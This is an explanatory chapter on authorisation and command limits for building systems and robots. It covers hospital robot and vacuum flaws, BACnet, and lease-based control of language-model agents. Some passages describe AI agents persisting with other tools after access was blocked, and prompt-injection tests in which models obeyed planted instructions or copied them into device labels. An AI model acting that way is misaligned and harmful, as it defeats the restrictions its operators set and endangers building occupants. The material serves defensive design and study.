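Erbai was able to move twelve robots that belonged to another company because it had the right commands and permissions. A lift gateway or a cooling plant also has to decide which commands to carry out and which to refuse. Authentication checks who is sending a command, while authorisation checks whether that sender may give that command to that device now. A hospital's fleet server may prove its identity and still have no reason to change the ventilation in an operating theatre.

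The authorisation boundary is where a system checks whether a machine may command a device and can refuse the command before the device acts on it. The boundary may be in a cloud server, a gateway or the device's own controller. Two makers of service robots left out essential checks at this boundary.

### The Aethon TUG server

Aethon's TUG robots carry medicines and supplies in hundreds of hospitals, according to Cynerio (2022), a company that sells security for hospital equipment. The TUG Home Base Server exchanges messages with the robots, the lift control panels and the computers staff use to track the fleet. Cynerio found in late 2021 that the server carried out commands without checking them. The security checks ran in the web browser of whoever was using the staff console, so that person could control them.

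CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists five flaws. Two are cases of missing authorisation, one of which let an outsider create accounts with full administrative rights. The most serious flaw, rated 9.8 out of 10, let an outsider take control of the robots without logging in. The CVE Program's record of it, *CVE-2022-1070*, classes it as missing authentication. The server therefore checked neither the sender nor the sender's permissions, so adding only a login would not have limited what each account could do.

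Cynerio found several hospitals whose servers were open to the internet, and reports that it could control each hospital's robots from its own laboratory. The evidence about lifts and doors is weaker, because the researchers saw controls in the console that could interfere with lifts and doors but did not try most of the dangerous actions. Their investigation began with unusual network traffic that seemed to come from lift and door sensors.

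Aethon fixed the flaws in version 24 of the server software, and told CISA that it had checked every site for a working firewall and updated the systems. HC3's *ICS Advisory* (2022), an alert from the US health department, passed the warning to hospitals on 13 April. At the time, CISA knew of no public tools for attacking these flaws.

### One vacuum's credential and 7,000 others

In early 2026 the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wrote an app to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a video game controller. The app sent DJI's servers the vacuum's security token, a digital pass meant to prove that he owned it. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that the servers accepted the token for nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries. He could see through their cameras, listen through their microphones and obtain floor plans of their owners' homes.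 He reported this to the news site The Verge, which contacted DJI.

Authentication worked, because Azdoufal was a real customer with a valid token. But the servers did not check that the token and the vacuum belonged to the same customer. A server should refuse a request if the token belongs to one customer and the vacuum to another.

The DJI server that passed messages between vacuums and apps did not enforce access lists, which set out the messages each user may read or send. DJI pointed out that it had always encrypted the connection. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, replied that encryption protects messages between a device and the server but does not restrict users the server has already admitted.

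DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* describes a "backend validation issue" that the company found in late January, before two outside researchers reported it. The company released updates on 8 and 10 February and found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. DroneXL, citing The Verge, reports that a DJI spokesperson had called the flaw fixed shortly before Azdoufal demonstrated that thousands of vacuums were still reporting to him. DJI also lists three security certifications for the Romo, but does not say whether the tests for them covered this check.

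Popular Science reproduces a social media post that gives a higher figure, over 10,000 robots, and says the flaw allowed control of their movements. If that is right, the flaw could have affected devices that DJI did not make. In the house that Ozmen and colleagues modelled, a moving vacuum was enough to unlock the patio door. Someone able to start thousands of vacuums could have triggered motion rules in some of their owners' homes, though none of the accounts describes this happening.

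Authorisation matters more when credentials are stolen, because a thief with a valid credential passes authentication. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a survey by the security company Thales in which 67% of organisations that had suffered cloud attacks named credential theft as a technique. With an ownership check, a thief with one stolen Romo token would have reached only one vacuum.

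### Seven questions about one command

Suppose a hospital's fleet server sends a door controller a request to open the pharmacy door for a delivery robot at 14:05. The boundary has to check seven things about the request.

| Question | Acceptable answer | Example of a request to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking? | The hospital's fleet server, with proof of identity | An unknown program on the same network |
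| On whose behalf? | Delivery robot 4, on a job that a pharmacist ordered | A cleaning robot with no job there |
| Which device? | The pharmacy's corridor door | The controlled-drugs cabinet |
| Which operation? | Open once | Switch off the lock |
| Within what values? | Hold open for up to 20 seconds | Hold open for an hour |
| For how long does the permission last? | Until 14:15 | The same request at 16:00 |
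| Given what current state? | Robot 4 is at the door and the pharmacy is staffed | Robot 4 is two floors away |

DJI's servers had an answer to the first question but did not check the third. Aethon's server did not reliably check even the first.

The boundary needs information from several sources to answer all seven. A certificate can establish the sender's identity, but the current state has to come from sensors or other systems. If the fleet server reports that robot 4 is at the door, a fault in that server can produce a false report and open the door. A sensor beside the door that the fleet server does not control makes the last check much stronger.

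Writing a separate rule for every case is rarely practical. With 20 machines, 500 devices and four operations on each device, there are 40,000 combinations to allow or refuse. Administrators therefore tend to write rules for groups of devices, such as "the fleet server may open ground-floor doors". If the pharmacy is on the ground floor, that rule covers its door, even if nobody considered the pharmacy when writing it.

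The value limit in the table applies to one permission. A device can also have limits on every command it receives, whoever sends it.

### What BACnet checks

Many building management systems communicate with their equipment through BACnet, a protocol that ASHRAE publishes as Standard 135. A BACnet device presents its data as objects with properties. The chilled-water set point, for example, might be an object whose present value is 6 °C. To change it, another machine sends a write request that specifies the object, the property and the new value.

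When several machines command the same equipment, each request also has a priority from 1 to 16, and the device follows the request with the lowest number. Priority 1 is for manual life-safety commands, 8 is for a human operator, and 16 is the default. If a learned controller writes 8 °C at priority 16 and an operator writes 6 °C at priority 8, the chiller uses 6 °C until the operator withdraws the command.

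Priority determines which command takes effect when commands conflict, but it does not restrict who may send them, because the sender chooses the number. In BACnet's ordinary network version, a write request contains no proof of the sender's identity. A device can refuse a write because a property is read-only or a value is out of range, but those rules usually apply to every sender. A few maintenance commands, such as restarting a device, can require a password. Unless the manufacturer has added its own restrictions, any program that can send messages to the chiller's controller can change the set point, and can outrank the operator by choosing priority 7.

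ASHRAE added a secure version, BACnet Secure Connect, in 2019. Each device has a digital certificate signed by an authority that the building's operator has approved. The device connects to a central hub over an encrypted link, and the two check each other's certificates. An outsider without a certificate cannot join the network or read its traffic.

The certificate shows that a device belongs on the network, but it does not list what the device may write. The secure version, as ASHRAE introduced it, would let an admitted lift gateway send a new set point to the chiller. The Romo servers had a similar gap, because they also treated admission to the network as permission over each device. The chiller's controller, or a filter between the two machines, would have to check whether the gateway may change the set point.

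A building can connect an older BACnet network to a secure one through a router, but the older devices still accept messages from anything on their own side without proof of identity. Products differ and the standard is still developing, so a building owner should test the installed system. An engineer can send a harmless write from the lift gateway to a spare object on the chiller's controller and see whether the controller refuses it.

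### Borrowed authority

A machine without permission can sometimes get a trusted machine to act for it. Suppose a hospital's cleaning robot may use the corridors but not enter the pharmacy. The fleet server may open every door, because it opens them for the delivery robots. Because of a fault or an intruder, the cleaning robot reports that its next job is in the pharmacy and asks the server to open the door. The server sends the door controller an authenticated request, and the door opens.

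The door controller correctly established that the request came from the fleet server and that the fleet server may open the pharmacy. It did not check the permissions of the cleaning robot that originally made the request. Computer scientists call a trusted machine in this position a "confused deputy", after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to update a billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the place to store some output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

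The Tartu hospital team's card-swiping device has the same weakness. The door's controller could check only the card, so unless the device checked the messages it received, any machine that could send it one could use the card to open the door. A machine can also gain authority through a physical channel. In Ozmen and colleagues' house, the vacuum set off the motion rule, which had permission to unlock the patio door.

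One remedy is for the fleet server to tell the door controller which robot made the request. The controller then allows only what both the server and the robot may do. If the server may open 40 doors and the cleaning robot may use 25 of them, a request for the cleaning robot can open only those 25. The controller still depends on the server to report the right robot.

Another remedy is to give the server no general permission. The pharmacist's order creates a pass that opens the pharmacy door once between 14:00 and 14:15. The delivery robot sends the pass to the server with its request, and the server forwards both to the door. The cleaning robot has no pass, so its request fails even if the server forwards it. But someone who copies the pass could use it until it expires, unless the door also checks that robot 4 is present.

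Neither remedy stops a person from following the robot through the door. Cynerio notes that TUG robots can enter parts of a hospital closed to most people, so a correctly authorised robot can let in an unauthorised person. Staff, or a sensor that counts what passes through the door, would have to detect this.

### How HearthNet grants a command

*HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a smart-home prototype that requires a short-lived pass, called a lease, for every command that changes a device. The prototype uses four language-model agents, each on its own machine. The root agent receives people's requests, divides them into tasks, and is the only agent that can issue leases. Two managers prepare the commands. One handles lights, speakers and similar equipment, and the other uses apps on an Android phone to control devices that offer no other connection.

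The fourth agent, the librarian, records events in Git, software that saves every version of a set of files and gives each version an identifier. The librarian has no device credentials and sends no commands. The lights and speakers have no agents of their own. Small fixed programs called adapters pass commands to them and can reject a command.

In one demonstration, a person sent the message "I'm working from home today", for which the system had no rule. The request went through these steps:

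1. **Ground.** The agents loaded the recorded state of the devices, the permission rules and the identifier of the latest version.
2. **Propose.** The root agent divided the request into tasks, and the managers turned them into commands, such as lights below 60% brightness, speaker volume below 30% and the television off. At this point the managers could not carry them out.
3. **Verify.** The root agent checked each proposal against the latest version, the person's current wishes and the permission rules.
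4. **Grant.** It issued a lease for each approved command.
5. **Execute.** The manager sent the command and its lease to the adapter, which checked the lease before passing the command to the device.
6. **Record.** The librarian stored the proposal, the decision and the result.

Each lease contains seven items:

- the manager that may use it;
- the device or type of device;
- the permitted operation and range of values;
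- the version of the recorded state on which the root agent based its decision;
- the version of the permission rules that it applied;
- an expiry time;
- a written reason for later review.

An adapter refuses a command if its lease is missing, has expired, does not cover the command, or refers to an outdated version. The lease contains the answers to most of the seven questions about the pharmacy door. It has no separate field for the person or machine behind the request, so that information can only go in the written reason.

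### Why an outdated command fails

A command can be correct when a machine prepares it and wrong by the time it reaches the device. Suppose a fleet server gets permission to open a fire door while the corridor beyond it is empty, then crashes. It restarts after two minutes and sends the stored command again, but a patient's bed is now standing against the door. A five-minute expiry time would not stop the command, but a version check would if the building's records included the bed's arrival.

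Zhan and colleagues tested this by restarting a manager during a demonstration. The manager sent a command from before the restart, with its old lease. The recorded state had since changed, so the root agent rejected the command before it reached a device. The manager then had to load the current state and request a new lease.

The version also helps settle conflicts between valid commands. In another demonstration, an evening timer proposed dimming the lights to 20% while the working-from-home settings were active. The root agent checked the record and kept the current settings because a person had requested them, while the timer was only a schedule.

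The check could reject too many commands in a large building. If one version identifier covered the whole building, any recorded change would make every pending command outdated. Suppose a command takes eight seconds to prepare and changes arrive at random moments. At one change a minute, about 12% of commands would be out of date on arrival, and at one change every two seconds, 98% would be. A hospital would therefore need separate versions for separate areas or devices, so that a change to a lamp on the third floor did not cancel a door request on the first. Zhan and colleagues describe the root agent as checking whether the relevant state has changed, but their test had too few devices to show how well it tells relevant changes from irrelevant ones.

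### Results and limits of the HearthNet test

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Outdated commands rejected | 5 of 5 |
| Expired or invalid leases rejected | 5 of 5 |
| Valid commands wrongly rejected | 0 |
| Conflicts detected and resolved | 5 of 5 |
| Working-from-home requests completed | 4 of 5 |
| Events saved in the record | 153 of 153 |

The one request that failed did so because the manager on the phone mistook one app icon for another. The error was unrelated to leases, and the researchers used the record to find it afterwards.

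With only five trials, a check that missed 45% of outdated commands would still catch all five about 5% of the time. The small sample matters less here than it would for a learned controller, because comparing two identifiers gives the same result every time. Failures are more likely in untested situations, such as two managers requesting the same device at the same moment. Zhan and colleagues report zero false rejections but not how many valid commands they tested.

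Zhan and colleagues have tested nothing larger than four agents and about ten devices in one place. They assumed that agents might crash but would otherwise behave honestly. They did not test a hijacked agent or an attacker who deliberately resends old commands. The restarted manager resent its command by accident, so the rejection of that command is not evidence about either attack.

The adapters follow fixed rules, but the root agent uses a language model to interpret requests and resolve conflicts. A misleading message could therefore cause it to issue a valid lease for a harmful command, and the adapter would accept the command. The permission rules would limit the damage to commands that the manager could be granted under some circumstances.

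Some systems restrict the model earlier in the process. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (Zhou, 2026) reviews Trail, a system in which the model can choose only from a list of rooms, devices and operations that exist in the home. Trail also declines an instruction when its confidence is low. The list prevents commands to devices that do not exist, but it does not establish whether a particular person or machine may command the devices that do.

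### Standing permissions and permissions scaled to risk

A standing permission, such as the fleet server's permission to open every door, stays in force until somebody removes it. It is simple to set up, quick to check, and works without a central server. But it stays in force even after the reason for it has gone, for example when a robot moves to another ward or a contractor finishes a job.

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of security for language-model agents, argue that permissions should instead depend on how far the system can trust the agent at that moment. They propose a ratio:

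safety margin = (trust in the information × trust in the plan) ÷ risk of the action

If the margin is high, the agent acts alone. If it is moderate, a person has to confirm the action, and if it is low, the system refuses. In the following example, which uses invented values, a person has to confirm any action with a margin from 1 to 2, and trust in the plan is fixed at 0.9. Trust in the information is 0.9 for a job from the hospital's own ordering system and 0.5 for an e-mail from outside.

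| Action | Risk | Job from the ordering system | Request in an outside e-mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a meeting room's set point | 0.2 | 4.05: act | 2.25: act |
| Open the pharmacy door | 0.5 | 1.62: ask a person | 0.90: refuse |
| Stop an isolation room's ventilation | 0.9 | 0.90: refuse | 0.50: refuse |

With a standing permission, the pharmacy door would open for both requests. The scaled version catches the one based on the e-mail because it takes the source of the information into account. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the numbers. If the risk of opening the pharmacy door were set at 0.4 instead of 0.5, the robot could open it without asking anyone whenever the job came from the ordering system. An attacker could also raise the trust score by making an e-mail look like an order.

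If a hospital's robots make 360 trips a day, each through two controlled doors, and staff must confirm one door request in ten, the staff receive 72 prompts a day, or one every 20 minutes on average. People who confirm that many routine requests are likely to stop reading them closely.

Shi and colleagues also show that no program can decide in advance, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever attempt a forbidden action. They take this as proof that fixed permissions cannot work for such agents. But a fixed permission can block an action even if no one can predict whether an agent will attempt it. For example, a door controller can reject all robot requests at night, whatever the robot's software does.

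Their practical argument is stronger. An agent with permission to read e-mail can use it to summarise a meeting or to collect password-reset links, and a fixed rule allows both. Likewise, a robot with standing permission to open the pharmacy door can open it for a delivery or for a thief. A lease can tie the permission to a particular job, which deals with much of this problem without a trust score. It seems sensible for buildings to use standing permissions for harmless actions, leases for doors and shared plant, and human confirmation for a short list of rare and dangerous commands.

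### Who can change the boundary

A boundary restrains a machine only if neither the machine nor whoever controls it can change the boundary. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) sets out a method for testing this. The method is to work out which people or organisations, alone or together, could make an action happen by any route, including software updates and password recovery. The paper is an August preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It comes from a security company and applies the method to that company's own protocol, among other cases.

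The worked example is a device that signs data digitally, but the same reasoning applies to a hospital door. In normal use, the door opens only if the fleet operator's server sends a request and the security department's controller accepts it. Suppose a maintenance contractor, who would not appear in a diagram of this normal process, can also install new software on the lock and then open it through a service menu. The smallest groups that can open the door are now the fleet operator together with the security department, or the contractor alone.

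The fleet operator could defeat the controller in four ways:

- **Change it.** The operator can edit the list of robots that the controller accepts.
- **Satisfy it.** The controller opens the door for any valid job number if the robot is nearby, and the fleet server supplies both facts.
- **Disable it.** The operator can put the controller into a test mode that accepts every request.
- **Avoid it.** The operator can open the lock through a separate maintenance connection.

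The log might look normal in the first three cases, because the controller still receives and approves each request. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a networked device that has a safety interlock, which blocks commands under unsafe conditions. With diagnostic software installed, a command can bypass the interlock. In another version, the command goes through the interlock, but somebody has forced it to accept everything. The interlock appears in the same place on the diagram in both cases.

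Extra approvals do not help if one party controls them all. A rule may require two of three managers to approve a command, but if one IT desk can reset all three passwords, that desk can supply both approvals. Aethon's browser checks failed for a similar reason, since they ran on the computer of the person they were meant to restrain.

Wu and colleagues apply the same test to records. If the fleet operator can delete the door controller's refusals, and the operator's own log is the official account, an investigator will find only successful deliveries. HearthNet sensibly gives record-keeping to a separate agent, the librarian. But the librarian's store also holds the permission rules and version identifiers that the root agent uses to make decisions. Unless something else checks changes to that store, a faulty librarian could widen a manager's permissions without sending a command.

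These cases are worked examples, not observations of deployed systems, and the method can miss a route that nobody lists. In the company's own protocol, the normal process needs five independent parties, but replacing a certificate reduces the number to three. Wu and colleagues leave open whether anyone could bypass the deployed version.

### When a command is urgent

Lease checks added little delay in HearthNet, taking less than a hundredth of a millisecond in at least 95% of cases. The working-from-home request took a median of eight seconds, nearly all of it spent deciding what to do, with each language-model step usually taking between one and five seconds. A building can often make such decisions in advance. For example, a fleet server could obtain leases for both doors on a delivery route before the robot sets off, so that the robot does not wait at either. Each lease would have to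 last for the whole trip, which leaves more time for conditions to change, so each door should still check the current state when the robot arrives.

An authorisation system that cannot respond at all is more dangerous than a slow one. Only HearthNet's root agent can issue leases, and its language model runs on an outside company's servers, so the home gets no new leases if the internet connection fails. That is acceptable for mood lighting, but in a fire an exit door must open without waiting for a lease.

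Standing permissions suit emergencies because people can agree on the response beforehand. A smoke detector may release the exit doors at any time, through a local connection that works without the fleet server or the internet. The permission should cover that action alone, so the detector cannot also open the pharmacy.

In Wu and colleagues' terms, the emergency release is another route to the same door, and the test has to include it. If the fleet server can also send the smoke signal over the network, it can open every exit door without a lease. The door controller should therefore accept the signal only from the detectors' own circuit, and log each release where the fleet operator cannot delete the entry.

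## Limits on what a permitted command can do

A machine with permission to command a device can still send a bad value, send too many commands, or send a sensible command to too many devices at once. Limits on the command itself stop some of these mistakes, but each kind of limit misses others.

A hypothetical conference centre has 40 rooms, each with its own air-conditioning unit. At one o'clock on a summer afternoon the rooms are empty and at 27 °C. Meetings begin at three, when electricity also becomes more expensive, so a learned controller with permission to change every unit sets all 40 to 21 °C at once. Each unit draws 2 kilowatts (kW) while its compressor runs, and cools its room by 3 °C an hour. Cooling the rooms by 6 °C would therefore draw 80 kW for two hours, but the electrical panel that feeds the units has only 50 kW to spare.

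### Ranges and speed limits

A range limit rejects any value outside set bounds. A unit that accepts 18 °C to 28 °C would reject 6 °C, which a faulty program might send by mistaking the size of a change for the target temperature. All 40 units would accept 21 °C, however, because a range limits neither the size of a change nor the number of units that receive it. Older equipment may have no standard field for a range. ASHRAE added one in 2012 for BACnet's "value objects", which hold numbers such as set points.

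A speed limit caps how far a value can move in a given time. Suppose each unit lets its set point move by 1 °C every 15 minutes. The request now takes effect in six steps, from 26 °C at one o'clock to 21 °C at a quarter past two. A room loses only 0.75 °C in 15 minutes, so it stays warmer than its set point until three o'clock. Every compressor therefore still starts at one and runs for two hours, and the electrical load is the same as before.

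With a limit of 1 °C every 30 minutes, each compressor would run for 20 minutes and stop for ten, which cuts the average load by a third. All 40 would still start together at the beginning of each half-hour, and the rooms would not reach 21 °C until ten to four. Speed limits work better where a large jump causes the problem. In the Indiana house, a large jump in the set point turned on the electric backup heater, and two smaller steps avoided this.

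Limiting the number of changes helps when a controller keeps reversing its own commands, or when two controllers keep correcting each other. A limit of four changes an hour on each unit doesn't block the request, which makes only one change per unit. But if the request is carried out in 15-minute steps, the steps use up all four changes by a quarter to two, and a technician who tries to cancel it at ten to two has to wait until two o'clock. Cancellations therefore need to be exempt from the limit.

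### Quotas and time limits

A quota caps how much of a shared resource one sender may use. The centre could allow the learned controller 50 kW, enough for 25 units, and make the other 15 wait until the first 25 finish. This quota doesn't limit other devices on the panel, so if ten delivery robots start charging at 1.5 kW each while the 25 units are running, the panel is 15 kW over its limit even though the controller has kept to its quota.

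Quotas also suit lifts. In the illustrative lift, where ten robot trips an hour raised the mean wait to 4.5 minutes, a quota of five trips an hour would keep it at 2.5 minutes. But the robots could still make all five trips during a ten-minute shift change, and a robot that blocked the doors for five minutes would use only one trip of the quota. A quota on minutes of lift time would include the time the doors were blocked.

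A time limit cancels a command after a set period. If the learned controller crashed at ten past one, a six-hour limit would return the units to 27 °C at seven in the evening, so they would not cool empty rooms all night. VOLTTRON, open-source software for running control programs in buildings, has a related time limit. According to its *Actuator Agent*, a program can book a device for a scheduled period, and a low-priority program that loses its slot has 60 seconds by default to clean up. VOLTTRON's *Platform Driver Framework* recommends booking where commands might conflict, but a program can also command a device directly without a booking.

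Leases in HearthNet limit how long the manager can send a command. When a lease expires, a light that the command has already dimmed stays dim.

Time limits can also cause surges. Suppose the controller had raised the cooling setpoints in 40 occupied rooms by 6 °C to save energy while electricity was expensive. If all 40 commands expired in the same second, 40 compressors would start together. Giving the rooms different expiry times would spread the load.

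### Interlocks and fallback

A safety interlock applies no matter who sends the command. Siemens' manual section *Power failure recovery, Centralized alarm monitoring, Overriding dos* describes a heat pump controller that, by default, ignores direct commands to the fan, the compressor and the valve that switches between heating and cooling. Staff can enable an override, but it bypasses the minimum running and resting times, and the manual warns that misuse can permanently damage the equipment.

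In the conference centre, such an interlock might keep a compressor that stopped at 12:58 off until 13:03. The other compressors would start at 13:00, because each interlock protects only its own machine. The panel's circuit breaker responds to the total current, but if it tripped, it would cut power to all 40 units and everything else on the panel.

Like an authorisation check, an interlock is useful only if the learned controller cannot change it, so the controller should have no access to the override setting in the Siemens example. Fixed logic also makes an interlock easier to check. The testing company Intertek (2025) notes that ISO 13849 and IEC 62061, two established standards for safety-related control systems, call for defined, traceable and repeatable behaviour. An engineer can demonstrate this much more easily for a five-minute resting time than for a neural network.

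A fallback setting takes over when the controller stops sending messages. Johnson Controls' *Network occupancy override timeout* (2024) describes a heating and cooling unit that expects regular messages from the building management system about whether the building is in use. If none arrives for 15 minutes (the default), the unit switches to its settings for an occupied building. This wastes energy if the failure happens at night, but it avoids leaving people in a building on its night settings during the day. If one server failure cuts off messages to 40 units, all of them may switch at about the same time, which could cause the same surge as the original request.

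Some systems send a regular "heartbeat" so that a device can detect sooner when communication has stopped. In VOLTTRON's *Heartbeat Signal*, the platform writes 1 and 0 alternately to a chosen point on the device, and the device should resume normal operation when the changes stop. The heartbeat shows only that the platform is running, so it can continue even if a control program on that platform crashes or keeps sending bad set points.

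### BACnet's 16 priority levels

According to the rule that ASHRAE (2025) reproduces from the standard, each commandable value in a BACnet device has 16 slots, one for each priority level. A command stays in its slot even while a command at a lower-numbered level overrides it. To withdraw a command, the sender writes an empty value, called Null, to the same slot.

Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* and Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* (2022) use nearly the same names for the levels. The examples below apply them to the conference centre.

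| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual life safety | A firefighter's switch stops a fan |
| 2 | Automatic life safety | A smoke detector stops a fan |
| 5 | Critical equipment control | A protection circuit stops an overheating motor |
| 6 | Minimum on/off | A compressor rests for five minutes |
| 8 | Manual operator | A technician sets a room to 24 °C |
| 14 | Free for the building to assign | The learned controller sets 21 °C |
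| 16 | Default | A program sends a command without a priority |

Levels 3 and 4 are also free to assign. Johnson Controls uses level 7 for delaying heavy equipment, while Siemens leaves it free.

When the technician withdraws the 24 °C command from slot 8, the unit returns to 21 °C because the learned controller's command is still in slot 14. If that happens at eight in the evening, the unit resumes cooling an empty room. Fire commands work the same way. Once the smoke detector's "off" leaves slot 2, the fan follows the next command in the list.

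A command can succeed without changing anything. *Security and Human-Centered Assessment of BACnet-Controlled DALI Infrastructure* describes a test on a lighting system in a university-style teaching testbed.

In that 2026 assessment, the researchers wrote a value at level 8 while a level 2 command was active. Their tool reported that it had updated the property, although the lights would have kept following the level 2 command. A learned controller that treated this reply as proof that the lights had changed would learn from a change that never happened.

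### Commands that outlast their sender

The rule that ASHRAE reproduces sets no expiry time for commands. A command stays in its slot until somebody replaces or withdraws it, even if the program that sent it has crashed or the building has ended the supplier's contract. If the old controller wrote 21 °C at level 14 and its replacement writes at level 15, the units accept the new commands and stay at 21 °C.

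*Quiver* (2016) describes an experiment in a university building where the arrangement worked as intended. The facilities managers gave the researchers one fixed priority level, and the researchers had to hand control back after each test so that normal operation could resume.

Support forums describe cases where a device did not return to normal control after a command. In *volttron actuator agent rpc revert not working*, a user's program set values at level 10 on a building's heating and cooling controllers, waited two minutes and ran the command to undo them, but a scan still found the program's values in place. In *SE8350U0B relinquish control* (2024), engineers switched a compressor output on and off by hand while installing new air handlers, and one unit's output then stayed in the last state they had set. *Points are not responding to Plain English program control* (Picard, 2018) traces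 a similar fault to an operator's level 8 command, which blocks a program writing at level 10 until somebody releases it. These posts cannot show how common the fault is.

A program can empty its slots before it shuts down but not after it crashes, so the building needs another way to find old commands. ASHRAE (2022) specifies how a BACnet device can record when a command last changed a value, and defines a field for the command's source. Staff could use both to find commands from senders that are no longer active. Siemens lighting controls offer both permanent overrides, at level 8, and temporary ones, at level 13.

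### The Device Context Protocol test

A language model may put almost anything in a command, so the limits on its commands have to cover more than temperatures. Yang (2026), in *Device Context Protocol*, proposes a way for such models to control small devices. A program called the bridge checks every call from the model against a description of the device, which lists the operations, the permission each one needs, and the unit and range of each value. Stating the unit matters because a model asked to "raise the temperature to 72" may send 72 to a device that works in Celsius.

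Yang tested the bridge with a lamp that had three operations: set the brightness, change a text label, and reboot. He gave five language models from four companies 60 prompts designed to provoke bad calls, three times each. The prompts covered out-of-range numbers, wrong units, wrong types of data, operations that did not exist, operations without permission, and planted instructions. The models produced 675 usable calls. Yang recorded them and ran them through four validators:

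- his own bridge;
- the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect language models to tools;
- IoT-MCP, a version of MCP for small devices;
- OpenAPI, a format for describing web services, with ranges, text rules and permissions filled in.

The clearest difference was in permissions. The models made 138 calls to reboot the lamp when prompted to. The bridge and OpenAPI refused all 138, while both versions of MCP let them all through because neither checked the caller's permissions. The complete refusal is unsurprising, since the check only looks for a permission on a list.

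Range checks were needed less often because the models had already corrected most of the mistakes in the prompts. When asked to set the brightness to 200, for example, they usually sent 100. The bridge refused 11% of the calls that followed out-of-range prompts and 6% of those that followed prompts with confused units.

Planted instructions were harder to stop. Yang adapted seven templates from AgentDojo, a collection of attacks on language-model agents, and collected 160 calls. In seven calls the model followed the instruction and tried to reboot the lamp, which the permission check prevented. In the other 153 it copied the planted text into the lamp's label. The checks did not stop this because the model was allowed to change the label, the label was meant to contain text, and a range check applies only to numbers. The text could do harm later if another language model read the label and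 followed it.

The first version of the bridge had no rules for text. On an early set of 295 calls, it refused 30% of those with planted instructions, while OpenAPI refused 50%. Yang then added a maximum length and a pattern that the text must match, in 12 lines of code, and the bridge's refusal rate on the same calls rose to 50%. On the full set of 675 calls, it refused 125 of the 160 with planted instructions (78%). Because the 78% comes from a larger set of calls, only the rise from 30% to 50% measures the fix.

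The new limits still let 35 of the 153 labels through because they check a label's length and pattern, not its meaning. "Unlock the pharmacy door" has 24 characters, all letters and spaces, and would pass a rule that allowed up to 32 such characters. Having the model choose labels from a fixed list would prevent this, but users could no longer name their lamps freely.

The bridge would not have stopped the request in the conference centre. It checks each call separately and does not limit how often a sender may use a permission, so it would approve 40 valid calls in a row. It also runs on the host computer, and by default the device trusts any message that reaches it, so a program that reached the lamp by another route would avoid every check. Yang tested his own protocol on one simple device, and he replayed recorded calls, so the test did not show whether a model would try something else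 after a refusal.

### Restricting an agent's tools

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, observed an agent after a refusal. They connected language-model agents to Home Assistant, open-source software for smart homes, and gave them tools for only one of its interfaces. The agents could manage devices, connections to other services, and automations, which are stored rules that run by themselves, but they could not reach the operating system or the network settings. Each agent used a temporary token that the owner could revoke at any time. The test home combined dummy devices with real ones, such as a smart light, and contained no critical devices.

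The agents switched lights on and off and wrote working automations. When the researchers asked for information from the blocked parts of the system, the agent could not reach it but kept trying with the tools it did have. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez do not report how many times they ran this test or with which models, so their observation does not establish a success rate. The agent's behaviour suggests that a restriction has to cover every tool that leads to the same information or device.

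They had chosen not to use a narrower interface that Home Assistant provides for language models, because it excluded administrative tasks. With the wider interface, revoking an agent's token would not remove the automations it had already saved. If an agent had saved one that opened a window every morning, it would keep running, much as an old command remains in a BACnet slot.

The paper's F1 scores measure accuracy rather than safety, and fall both when an agent issues wrong commands and when it omits right ones. On 250 difficult tasks involving several devices, scores ranged from 28% to 90% across models and methods. On 25 cases of recovery from faults such as power cuts and cloud outages, no combination of model and method scored above 49%. The limits on a permitted command may therefore matter most during a fault, when the agent is most likely to choose the wrong command.

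### Why limits on single devices do not bound the total

If each of 40 units may add 2 kW, together they may add 80 kW. To keep the total within 50 kW, separate limits would have to hold each unit to 1.25 kW, but a compressor needs 2 kW, so no unit could start. A building-wide limit of 50 kW would let any 25 units run at once.

A limit on the rate of commands has to count the devices commanded rather than the messages sent. A rule that allowed ten commands a minute might count one message to 40 units as a single command. BACnet has had a service for writing to a whole group since 2012, and a draft that ASHRAE (2026) published for review adds a "Group Command" object, which stores lists of changes for groups.

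A limit must also be set in the unit of whatever is scarce, such as kilowatts on a panel, litres of air per second in a duct, or minutes of a lift's time. The total counted against it must cover every source, such as the robots' chargers and the technician's manual commands. A single limit cannot cover the whole building, because a request that is harmless for the panel may use up a duct's entire airflow.

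The system can also approve too much load when requests arrive close together. Suppose two controllers each ask for 30 kW when 50 kW is free. If the system checks both requests against the meter before either load has started, it approves both, and the panel is 10 kW over. The system should subtract each request from the spare capacity upon approval and return the capacity when the command ends. The meter is still necessary, because effects through heat or sound do not appear in the requests.

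### What limits cost

The checks add little delay. In Yang's measurements, a round trip to the device took 15.60 milliseconds with the full set of checks and 15.59 with a plain format that had none. The bigger drawback is that a limit can prevent savings. Suppose electricity costs 15p a kilowatt-hour before three o'clock and 35p afterwards. Cooling the 40 rooms takes 160 kilowatt-hours, which costs £24 if all of them finish by three. With the 50 kW quota, 15 rooms have to wait until after three, so the bill rises to £36 and 15 meetings begin in rooms at 27 °C.

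A controller that included the quota in its plan could avoid most of this by cooling 15 rooms from eleven o'clock and the other 25 from one o'clock. The only extra cooling would be to keep the first 15 rooms cool in the meantime. Limits cause more trouble when a controller runs into them than when it plans around them. They may also be tighter than necessary, and Luo and colleagues had to loosen several in their cooling plants.

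Refusing a command can be dangerous. A speed limit that protects a fan motor would also slow a fan that has to clear smoke, so life-safety commands need an exemption. Refusing half of a paired action may be worse than refusing all of it. If a program starts an isolation room's supply and extract fans together and a limit blocks the extract fan, the supply fan pushes air from the room into the corridor. BACnet allows this kind of partial result, since according to ASHRAE's text, when a device fails to carry out one item in a list of writes, the earlier items stay changed. Yang names the lack of all-or-nothing commands for several devices as a gap in his protocol.

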